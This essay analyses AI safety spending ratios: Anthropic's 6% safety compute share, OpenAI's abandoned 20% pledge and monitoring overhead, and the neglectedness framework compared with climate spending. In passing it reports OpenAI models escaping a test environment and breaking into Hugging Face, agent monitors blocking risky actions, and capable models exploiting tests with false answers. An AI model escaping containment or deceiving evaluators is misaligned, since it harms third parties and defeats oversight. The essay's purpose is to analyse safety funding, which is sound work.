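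The ratio of AI safety spending to capabilities spending is higher than the 1 to 10,000 that people often cite. With capital spending at $730 billion, that ratio would put safety spending at $73 million, but Coefficient Giving's public grants alone were more than five times that in 2025. If safety spending were $1 billion, the world would have to spend $10 trillion a year on AI capabilities, roughly a third of the output of the United States, for the ratio to be 1 to 10,000.

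The claim is no more accurate for earlier years. The ratio of safety funding in 2023 ($125 million) to the four companies' capital spending in 2024 ($250 billion) is 1 to 2,000, even though using the later, larger figure for capital spending favours the claim. Even Hilton's upper bound for 2020 gave only 1 to 6,800. The strict count of $220 million for 2025 gives 1 to 3,300 against capital spending in 2026, and the mismatch in years again favours the claim.

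Other published comparisons put the ratio in the hundreds. *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling* estimates that philanthropic safety spending of about $500 million is 0.1–0.5% of the AI industry's spending in 2025, or between 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 200. Its figure of $300 billion for the industry gives 1 to 600. Another comparison sets $250–400 million for safety against $100 billion for AI, which is between 1 to 400 and 1 to 250. Someone could defend 1 to 10,000 by counting only a small part of safety research, such as work on controlling systems far more capable than people, but would then need to count capabilities spending just as narrowly.

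### A falling ratio with growing funds

The ratio falls whenever safety spending grows more slowly than capabilities spending, even if safety spending is growing quickly. If safety spending grows by a factor of s in a year and capabilities spending by a factor of c, the ratio changes by a factor of s / c.

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027, up 37% from $730 billion. If safety spending rose from $1 billion to $1.2 billion over the same year, that would be good growth for a field of this size, but the ratio would still fall from 1:730 to about 1:830. Safety spending would have to reach $1.37 billion to keep the ratio constant.

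In 2026, though, philanthropy seems to be growing faster than capital spending. The companies spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. If spending grew at that rate over the whole year, they spent about $400 billion in 2025. Philanthropists gave $550 million that year, a ratio of about 1 to 730. The $1.8 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 would raise the ratio to about 1 to 410. Much of this improvement is only planned, and some of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation's wider definition of safety. But the improvement goes against the common assumption that safety funding falls further behind every year.

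AI safety may receive much more money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since gone public. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. This money is for all causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

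PierreChuzeville tries to estimate that share with a model. In its central scenario, yearly funding available for strict AI safety jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when both Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation can sell stock. The field would have too few people and organisations to use more than $920 million of that well in 2028, and could not absorb the full amount until 2033. Against $1 trillion of capital spending, the ratio would be 1 to 146 for the available money and 1 to 1,090 for the money the field could use. The dates deserve little trust, since the model's $410 million for 2027 is less than a quarter of what funders on the broad count already expect to give in 2026. Still, the money donors have set aside differs from the money researchers can spend, and a ratio based on the money set aside would make AI safety look much less neglected than it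 is.

The two sides of the ratio are also linked. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major safety donors such as Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn have much of their wealth in AI. Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value or revenue within two years. If donations and capital spending both fell by 80% as a result, to $200 million and $146 billion, the ratio would still be 1 to 730 despite the safety field's loss of income. One commenter on Chen's questions thought the loss might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

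## Safety's share of spending inside AI companies

Safety's share of spending can be far higher inside an AI company than across the economy. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) from July 13 to 20, a ratio of about 1 to 16. By comparison, the ratio of the whole field's spending on alignment and control work to the four big companies' capital expenditure is 1 to 730.

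Much of the gap between the two ratios comes from what they include on the capabilities side. The 1 to 730 ratio includes data centres still under construction and chips that will only be used to answer customers' questions, while the 1 to 16 ratio includes only the chips that one company's researchers used in one week.

### How Anthropic got 6%

Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, together with measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic argues for tracking compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help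 monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can more easily check how a cluster of chips was used than how researchers divided their attention.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, gives the fullest account of the method. Anthropic took the compute it used for AI R&D that week and calculated the share that went to safety research. It left out work that improved both safety and capabilities. It also left out its safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content and use a separate part of its compute. Anthropic calls the 6% figure conservative because of these two exclusions.

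The first exclusion could greatly affect the ratio. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to customers. If such work took 10% of R&D compute, counting all of it as safety would raise the ratio from 1:16 to about 1:5, and counting half would raise it to about 1:8. The other 94% of Anthropic's R&D compute covers everything except pure safety research, and some of it probably reduces risk.

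Whether classifiers count as safety makes a similar difference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the disclosures. In its invented example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research such as safety, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 19% to customers, with 7% idle. The ratio of other research to capabilities research is 1 to 16, the same as Anthropic's. Counting the classifiers as safety doubles it to 1 to 8.

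Two press reports agree on the 6% figure but disagree about what a second number that Anthropic released, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven R&D, meaning R&D that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven R&D's share of all R&D compute, in which case it doesn't measure safety work.

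A week is also a short time to measure. Large training runs start and stop, which changes safety's share even if safety researchers use the same amount of compute. The 6% would fall to about 3% if a new run doubled all the other R&D compute, and would rise to 11% if a run ended and the other compute halved.

The estimate can't be applied to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI either. Anthropic calls its measures prototypes and acknowledges that comparing companies would require a common method and independent verification. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have.

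### Why compute understates safety work

Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not directly measure the company's total effort on safety. Training a large model can occupy many chips for months, while a researcher looking for signs of deception in a finished model may need only a few chips for a few days.

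Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them working on safety, and each safety researcher uses a quarter as much compute as each of the others. Safety would get 6% of the compute but 20% of the people, or ratios of 1 to 16 in compute and 1 to 4 in staff. These staff numbers are invented, but they show that a company can give safety 6% of its compute and still have a fairly large safety team. A low share is more worrying if safety researchers can't get the chips for experiments they want to run.

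Safety's share of compute may match its share of research effort more closely as AI does more of the research. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. When an agent takes over a researcher's task, spending shifts from salaries to compute. If safety research becomes as automated as other research, a safety team that lacks compute will also lack workers.

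### What 6% is worth in dollars

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing help convert the 6% into dollars. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes that figure from the October prospectus. It covers the first half of 2026 and is nearly four times the $2.3 billion of a year earlier. Sacra, an investor research site, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone. These totals combine research with the cost of running Claude for customers, so they do not by themselves show how much went to research, let alone to safety.

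Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, so research took about 60% of the total. If that share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, research compute cost $5.9 billion that quarter, and safety's 6% of it came to about $355 million, or $1.4 billion a year.

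Research's share of compute has probably fallen since then as more went to serving customers, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. If research took only 20% of compute spending, safety compute would be worth a little under $500 million a year. The price of compute adds more uncertainty, because multiplying a share of compute by total spending assumes that safety researchers used the same mix of cheap and expensive chips as everyone else. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes its loss for the quarter mainly to $5 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and to charges for matching donations.

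Even the low estimate of Anthropic's safety compute is about half of 80,000 Hours' $1 billion estimate for the whole field, and the high estimate is well above $1 billion. Adding Anthropic's safety compute to the $1 billion would raise the economy-wide ratio from 1:730 to between 1:500 and 1:300. The increase would be smaller if the $1 billion already includes some company research.

The 6% figure leaves out the salaries of safety researchers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $2.9 billion for staff and other non-compute costs, which Epoch could not separate. If half of that $2.9 billion paid for research staff, a fifth of those staff worked on safety, and safety received the same 6% of research compute as in July 2026, safety would have received about $540 million of a $5.6 billion research budget, or about $1 for every $9 spent on other research.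 If only a tenth of the research staff worked on safety, the ratio would be 1 to 13.

A fixed share of Anthropic's compute spending grows quickly because the total does. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives $433 million for 2023 and an annual rate of nearly $40 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If research kept a steady share of that spending and safety kept 6% of research, spending on safety compute would quadruple every year while the ratio of safety to capabilities spending stayed at 1 to 16. Anthropic's safety research would look much less neglected each year in absolute terms, but the ratio would show no change.

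Anthropic's legal form does not set safety's share of the company's spending. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance investors' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Directors could meet that duty with a safety budget of almost any size.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI promised a much larger share in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. A new "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever would do the work.

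Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the 20% would soon have become a small share, because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. You puts growth in OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. If its capacity grew at the same rate, the promised compute would have fallen from 20% of the total in mid-2023 to less than 1% by mid-2026. Anthropic's 6%, by contrast, is a share of the compute it was using at the time.

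### The cost of monitoring

A separate 20% figure from OpenAI, published in August 2026, concerns a system that monitors the company's riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. It introduced the system after two events that summer. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework.

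The 20% is relative to the compute used by the work being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's compute. If the system covered everything the company did, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units of compute, or 17%. If it covered a tenth of the work, monitoring would take 2%.

Monitoring is an overhead cost that recurs every time a model does something risky enough to watch. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before the agents acted, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 conversations a week for another look, about 50 of which went to human reviewers.

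Safety research produces reusable methods and knowledge. A better way to detect deception can protect every later model at little extra cost. But if agents do twice as much work next year, the monitoring bill roughly doubles, even if nobody has learned anything new about making them safe. A company can therefore raise its safety spending considerably by running more agents under the same rules, without doing any more research.

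Monitoring can still be as valuable as research. A monitor that stops an agent from breaking into another company prevents harm immediately, while a research project may fail. But the two need separate counts, because spending on monitoring doesn't show much about whether anyone is working on the problems that monitors can't catch. Anthropic similarly left classifiers out of its 6%.

Some safety measures barely appear in spending figures. In August OpenAI said that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Such a pause mainly delays the company's work and perhaps loses it sales, and no safety budget records either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed commentary on the prospectus, thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness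 to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, some of those sacrifices may be delays or lost sales, which a ratio of budgets would miss.

### Where extra safety compute comes from

A company can give safety researchers more compute by taking it from capabilities research or from customers. Only the first slows the development of new capabilities, but the ratio of safety to capabilities research is almost the same either way. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, with 40 serving customers, 56 going to capabilities research and 4 to safety research. If it doubles safety research by taking 4 units from customers, the ratio becomes 8 to 56, or 1 to 7. If it takes them from capabilities research instead, the ratio becomes 8 to 52, or 1 to 6.5.

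*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. In one simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company develops AI at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with most of the shift coming early, lowers that chance to 51%. When the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. The initial chances are assumptions, and the size of the reduction depends on how much a unit of safety research is assumed to help, which nobody has measured well. Still, the model gives a reason to look at a company's entire compute budget, including the part that serves customers, and not only at how researchers divide their share.

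### Choosing among the ratios

The ratios below differ by a factor of more than 100, but they are compatible because they measure different things. The first is useful for judging whether safety research can keep up with data centre construction. If the concern is that a company gives its own safety team too few chips, the research compute ratio is more useful, preferably measured over several months and reported with a staff count.

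The table's ratio for all of Anthropic's compute is based on the assumption that research still takes 60% of it, as in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Safety would then have 3.6% of the total. If research took 20%, the ratio would be 1 to 82.

| Safety side | Other side | Ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control work worldwide, $1 billion a year | Capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | 1 to 730 | How does the field's funding compare with the growth of computing capacity? |
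| Anthropic's safety research compute | All its other compute, including customers' | about 1 to 27 | How much of the company's computing goes to making AI safer through research? |
| Anthropic's safety research compute | All its other R&D compute, July 13–20, 2026 | 1 to 16 | How do safety researchers fare in the competition for chips? |
| Anthropic's safety research compute and pay, 2025 (rough guess) | The rest of its research budget | about 1 to 9 | How much of the company's research effort goes to safety? |
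| OpenAI's monitoring compute | The work it monitors | 1 to 5 | How much does it cost to watch risky work? |

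## The case for counting only spending on the problem

The argument for the absolute measure is that earlier spending uses up the best opportunities, so later spending achieves less. 80,000 Hours' career guide, *How to make a difference*, gives the example of childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa. In the 2000s, extending it would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Organisations such as Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, have since taken most of those opportunities. The cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life, so each dollar saves about a tenth as many lives.

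Spending that drives a problem doesn't use up opportunities in this way. When a company builds a data centre, researchers still have just as many untried ways to detect deception in AI models, and a new oil well doesn't reduce the number of promising battery designs left to develop. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) describes diminishing returns in terms of people instead of money: the 100,000th person to work on an issue will probably achieve less than the 100th, all else being equal. Adding people who make the issue worse doesn't change how many are already working on it.

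### Counting harmful spending twice

Harmful spending still matters on this view, but the framework already covers it under importance when it makes a problem bigger and under tractability when it makes the problem harder to solve. Including it under neglectedness as well would count it twice. 80,000 Hours warns that informal uses of the framework can lead to double counting, though it doesn't discuss harmful spending.

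Suppose two cities each spend $10 million a year on cleaning their air. Companies invest $100 million a year in polluting factories in the first city and $1 billion in the second, so pollution takes 1,000 years of healthy life annually in the first city and 10,000 in the second. In both cities, a 1% rise in clean-up spending prevents 0.1% of the harm. An extra $100,000 therefore saves one year of healthy life in the first city and ten in the second.

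The absolute measure correctly treats the two cities as equally neglected. The problem is ten times as important in the second city, so the next dollar does ten times as much good there. On the ratio measure, the second city is also ten times as neglected, at 1 to 100 against 1 to 10. Multiplying that by the tenfold difference in importance makes the next dollar seem to do a hundred times as much good there, because the factories are counted twice.

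Harmful spending can also reduce what the next dollar achieves. If the second city's factories are so dirty that a 1% rise in clean-up spending prevents only 0.01% of the harm, the extra $100,000 saves one year of life in either city, even though the ratio is still 1 to 100. Anyone who records the factories under importance or tractability has to work out whether they raise or lower the value of extra spending, whereas someone who uses the ratio will always count them as a reason to give more.

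80,000 Hours' own assessments already include harmful activity indirectly. For factory farming, it counts the roughly 75 billion chickens slaughtered each year under scale, its name for importance. Its neglectedness assessment counts only the $410 million spent on the problem. For climate change, scale depends on projected warming, which depends on how much fossil fuel people will burn. Its profile of power-seeking AI gives competition and profit as reasons companies might build dangerous systems, and a separate section on neglect counts only the people working to reduce the risks. A reader who accepts that account of the danger and then cites the ratio of 1 to 730 as further evidence for working on AI safety counts the race between AI companies twice.

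One could keep the ratio and take harmful spending out of importance instead. 80,000 Hours accepts other ways of counting effort as long as they are consistent across the factors. But importance would then have to measure how dangerous AI would be if nobody paid to make it more capable, and that danger would presumably be small.

### Climate change and AI by total spending

In 2016, 80,000 Hours gave climate change a neglectedness score of 2 out of 12. *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (Martin Hare Robertson, 2019) recounts that 80,000 Hours started from spending of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and cut this to an "effective" $10–100 billion. It made the cut because much of the money would have gone to the same things anyway, did not address extreme risks, or was badly allocated. The discount makes sense on the absolute measure, because money that misses the best opportunities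 leaves them for the next donor. Money that makes the problem worse also leaves those opportunities open, so it counts as zero.

80,000 Hours' later profile, *Climate change*, compared over $600 billion of climate spending in 2020 with $10–50 million for reducing risks from AI, which makes climate spending 12,000 to 60,000 times as large. The AI figure, from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, is now far too low. With $1 billion for AI alignment and control and 80,000 Hours' 2024 figure of $1.265 trillion for climate finance, climate spending is about 1,300 times as large.

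That climate figure had nearly doubled since 2022, and it was one reason 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top category in 2024. Another was that the outlook had improved. In 2014, current policies were projected to lead to about 3.9°C of warming by 2100; ten years later, the projection was about 2.7°C. 80,000 Hours thought climate change more tractable than some of its top problems, but not by enough to make up for the differences in scale and neglectedness. It also said the world should spend more on climate change, and noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had called for three to six times the current funding. These views are consistent, because a problem can deserve much more money from the world even if one more person would do more good elsewhere.

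An older comparison on the EA Forum reached a similar conclusion from badly matched figures. It compared the $140 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI risk in total with climate finance of about $500 billion a year, and described the second as around 10,000 times higher. The ratio of those figures is only about 3,600, but the grants cover several years and the climate finance covers one. If the grants covered five years, Open Philanthropy gave an average of $28 million a year, and climate finance was about 18,000 times higher. The comparison also exaggerated the gap by leaving out every other funder of AI safety, and narrowed it by including large grants to OpenAI and a think tank that the writer thought did little technical safety research.

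All-time spending is sometimes the right measure. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria nets last only about two years, so recent spending determines how much good the next net will do. Researchers need to invent a malaria vaccine only once, so all past spending on the search is relevant. Parts of AI safety may be more like the vaccine. If so, the climate total would also have to cover many years, and ten years at $500 billion would be about 36,000 times Open Philanthropy's $140 million.

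### Neglected solutions to well-funded problems

A large total can hide good opportunities that nobody has taken. The world spends heavily on preventing nuclear war, for instance, but very little on finding ways to grow food without sunlight if one happens. One Forum writer proposes measuring the neglect of solutions instead of problems, because 80,000 Hours' standard example of a crowded area, mass immunisation, is itself a solution.

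80,000 Hours agrees that parts of climate change are neglected, such as clean energy technology and how warming could worsen other catastrophic risks. It adds that shifting a small share of such a large budget can put a lot of money to better use. Redirecting 0.1% of climate finance would move nearly $1.3 billion, more than the entire $1 billion for AI alignment and control. This is a good reason for some people to work on a crowded problem, although they would probably be competing with many others who want to redirect the same money.

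Counting spending by solution has two drawbacks. People may have neglected a solution because they examined it and found that it doesn't work. It is also hard to know which solutions others are funding. The same Forum writer cited rainforest protection as a neglected solution to climate change, and a commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded. Totals for whole problems are cruder but easier to check. They are also more useful to someone planning a career of several decades, because the best solutions will change in that time.

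### Differences in how fast returns fall

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that the more neglected cause may not offer the better return, even if returns diminish everywhere. Suppose one charity's first million dollars saved 60 lives and its tenth million saved 50, while another's first million saved 400 and its hundredth saved 200. The second charity has ten times the funding and its returns have fallen faster, but it is still the better place to give.

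The framework can handle this case because the second charity would score higher on importance or tractability, but comparing spending alone would have favoured the wrong charity. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, treats total spending as only a proxy for what donors care about, and argues that returns fall more slowly for bigger problems because they have more good opportunities to use up. That would favour climate change, where replacing the world's energy system can absorb trillions of dollars. This effect would have to be very large to cancel out a 1,300-fold gap in spending, although 80,000 Hours doubts that problems differ as much as its scores imply.

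For some problems, returns may not diminish. Another Forum essay describes problems where nearly all the benefit arrives when the solution is complete, and suggests a vaccine and AI alignment as possible examples. If every step is necessary, the first million dollars is worth no more than the last. 80,000 Hours' method partly addresses this by using probabilities. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as certainly solving a tenth of it, so early research can have value long before anyone finishes. But the absolute measure depends on early research being worth more than late research, which this doesn't prove.

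Returns might even rise as a field grows. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that moral and political movements often gain momentum this way, because each new protester or donor makes the cause more visible and harder for politicians to ignore. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, but expects them to diminish in larger fields. A 2025 analysis counted 1,100 people in AI safety, well above that threshold. The objection is more convincing for public campaigns than for technical research, where a new researcher mostly has to find something that earlier ones missed.

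### Underfunded compared with what?

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, asks whether a neglected problem is "getting the response it deserves". By that standard, climate change is badly neglected. Hare Robertson similarly argued for judging spending against the amount needed to solve the problem, and cited a United Nations statement that the world had to increase its efforts three- to fivefold to limit warming to 1.5°C.

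A commenter objected that giving expensive problems higher neglectedness scores takes the "cost" out of cost-effectiveness. Hare Robertson replied with an example in which one problem would take $100 to solve, another would take $200, and each has received $50. The second is further from a solution, so on this view it is more neglected. But if every dollar spent on a problem makes equal progress, the next dollar solves 1% of the first problem and only 0.5% of the second. If solving either would do the same amount of good, a donor should choose the first, which is less neglected on the needs-based measure.

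The cost of a solution still matters, but it belongs under tractability, where Hare Robertson also used it. Project Drawdown, which studies climate solutions, had estimated that 80 of them would cost $29.6 trillion over 30 years. Existing climate spending would provide about $13.9 trillion in that time, so doubling it would pay for most of the list. On this basis Hare Robertson raised the tractability score by two points, which represents a tenfold increase, and also raised the neglectedness score by two points. Both increases rest largely on the claim that plenty of useful climate work remains to be funded, so the revised profile may count that claim twice.

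Another problem with comparing spending to an ideal is that nearly every cause falls short of one. Another Forum writer points out that people still die because they lack a $3 bednet, and that charitable giving has stayed at around 2% of income for decades, so a dollar raised for one charity usually comes from another. The writer also objects to comparisons with richer industries, because almost any cause looks poorly funded beside something, such as the $15 billion a year Americans spend on ice cream. The useful comparison is with other causes a donor might support. Someone deciding where to donate is not considering data centres, so on this argument spending on them does little to help that person choose between AI safety and climate change.

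### Whose money counts

Adding up all spending assumes that a dollar from a government or company uses up the same opportunities as a dollar from a donor. One participant in a Forum exchange about nuclear risk disputed this. Governments probably spend billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, while philanthropists gave roughly $57–190 million in 2021. The participant thought donors could still find obvious work that nobody was doing, because governments won't pay outsiders to challenge their own policies.

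The other participant replied that all funding sources should count, even if not equally. Someone who counts only philanthropic money must also count only the part of the problem that philanthropy can solve, or the problem will look enormous and almost unfunded. This rule is fair but hard to apply, because nobody knows what share of climate change or AI risk philanthropy could solve.

Counting only philanthropic spending greatly narrows the gap between climate change and AI safety. Philanthropists give $6–10 billion a year to climate change. That is three to six times the roughly $1.8 billion that funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026, on a broad definition, and 11 to 18 times the $550 million they gave in 2025. A donor who thinks philanthropy funds work that governments and companies won't should expect AI safety's advantage from neglect to be far smaller than the 1,300-fold gap in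 total spending suggests.

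## The case for comparing it with spending that drives the problem

The absolute measure records how much money goes into a problem, but not how much work the problem now requires. Suppose a testing group has $10 million a year, and a thorough safety test of one AI model costs $1 million. If companies release 10 models a year, the group can test them all, and another million would buy nothing useful. If they release 40, the group can test only 10, and another million would pay for one more useful test. The absolute measure treats the two cases as equally neglected. Dividing the group's budget by the money companies spend on new models would show the difference.

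The claim that data centres and oil wells don't use up opportunities to do good is true, but the example also shows that they can create new ones. Returns diminish as a field runs out of good projects, and that takes longer if the activity it deals with keeps creating new ones.

### Work that grows with the driving activity

This argument is most convincing for work that has to be repeated, such as OpenAI's monitoring, where a fixed budget covers a smaller share of the company's agents as their number rises. It is weaker for research, since one good method could protect many later models.

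Even so, better models can make old safety methods obsolete. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn that more capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in testing, for example by producing false but convincing answers, and that larger models are harder to interpret. Some kinds of reliability improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. OpenAI likewise said that alignment research has to "keep pace" with more capable systems when it announced a $7.5 million grant in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

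In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026) assumes that danger doubles with every five-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and argues that safety's share of compute should rise too. On that assumption, a 20-point rise would make AI sixteen times as dangerous, so a safety budget that hadn't grown would be one-sixteenth as large relative to the danger. The writer admits that the assumption is heavily simplified.

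In energy, the equivalent of more AI models is more demand. Suppose a country builds enough clean power each year to supply another 30 terawatt-hours. If demand grows by 20 terawatt-hours, the new plants also replace 10 terawatt-hours of fossil power. If demand grows by 50, fossil power has to grow by 20, even though the clean energy budget is the same. But fossil fuel investment is a poor proxy for demand in countries that import their oil. A fixed budget also buys more clean energy as prices fall, which offsets some of the growth in demand.

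### Which side advances faster

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". If safety researchers have to solve certain problems before companies build dangerous systems, the outcome depends on which side finishes first.

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers with supporting notes, Lee makes the most explicit argument for comparing the two budgets. Lee reasons that in a race between alignment and capabilities, doubling alignment funding should have about the same effect as halving capabilities funding. Suppose researchers need eight years to learn how to control a certain kind of system, and companies will build it in four. If progress is proportional to money, doubling the researchers' budget lets them finish in four years, while halving the companies'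 budget means the companies take eight. Either way, the researchers finish when the system is built instead of four years later. Lee accepts that the effects may not match exactly, and that it might take four times the alignment funding to equal a halving of capabilities funding.

Changing the pace of capabilities progress can matter more than adding safety work. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with a safety-to-capabilities research ratio of 1:16 and shifts compute towards safety and customers until non-capabilities research has 11% and capabilities research has 19%. Safety research nearly triples, but the ratio rises much more, to about 1:1.7, mostly because capabilities research shrinks. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.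 The absolute measure of safety spending would not reflect that delay.

When the safety budget is small, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending hardly shows whether the compute for safety came from capabilities research or from customers. The source matters in Gan's model. Taking compute from capabilities research instead of from customers gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, though the world also spends longer exposed to the risks of each capability level.

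Spending also doesn't measure speed very well. Bengio and colleagues reported that investment in training leading models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these give roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute for three times the money. If safety funding also tripled, the ratio would stay constant, but safety research could still fall behind unless it became more efficient at a similar rate. In energy, the ratio probably understates clean energy's progress, because yearly additions of solar capacity have grown much faster than solar investment. The difference between clean energy's progress against fossil fuels and safety's progress against capabilities may therefore be even larger than the ratios suggest.

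### What a company or society puts first

Total safety spending can rise just because the AI industry has grown. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan points out that future money for such work depends on the share prices of AI companies, and says independent scrutiny of the industry is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

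A donor who owns AI shares might give 1% of their value to safety each year. If the shares triple in value and the companies triple their spending, the gift triples too. Safety is then less neglected on the absolute measure, although neither the donor nor the companies give it a higher priority than before. The ratio stays the same, which is an advantage if the aim is to measure how highly people prioritize safety, though the larger gift still pays for more research.

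The ratio also helps explain why safety spending is low. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, and reports that speed pays far better than safety. Companies with that much to invest could easily afford more safety research, so their low spending on it probably has more to do with weak commercial incentives than with a thorough search that found nothing worth funding.

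A company's priorities also depend on its competitors. Anthropic expects its measurements, including the 6% of research compute that went to safety, to change if AI companies agree to slow down. In energy, the ratio is an even weaker measure of concern for the climate, because investors often choose clean energy to save money or reduce fuel imports.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that audited reports would let AI companies prove what share of their compute goes to AI research. But if a company with a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 6 to 94 relabels six units of capabilities research as safety, its ratio becomes 12 to 88, or about 1 to 7, even though the research is the same. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works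 when companies reframe their research to avoid limits. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work be labeled as something else.

### Who uses such ratios

Climate analysts and campaigners mostly cite the clean-to-fossil investment ratio as good news. *IEA World Energy Investment 2026*, Redmond-King's (2026) comment for the British think tank Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, cites clean energy's lead of "around two to one" as evidence that the transition is keeping its momentum. The 350.org article uses a similar figure to celebrate record investment. Neither concludes that climate change is less neglected than other problems.

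AI researchers use ratios to ask for a larger share of spending to go to safety. Bengio and 24 colleagues, including several of the best-known scientists in the field, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They noted that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, or one for every 32 to 99 on other topics. One of the largest grants in AI safety has a similar aim. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the money should put rigorous alignment research on a "(closer to) even footing with the frontier labs".

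Others use ratios mainly for effect. Shortform's *#1079*, a summary of a podcast with the technology critic Tristan Harris, attributes a ratio of 1 to 2,000 to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. With capital spending of $730 billion, that ratio would put safety spending at $365 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone granted in 2025. The ratio conveys a real imbalance, but a donor would learn little from it about what another dollar would do.

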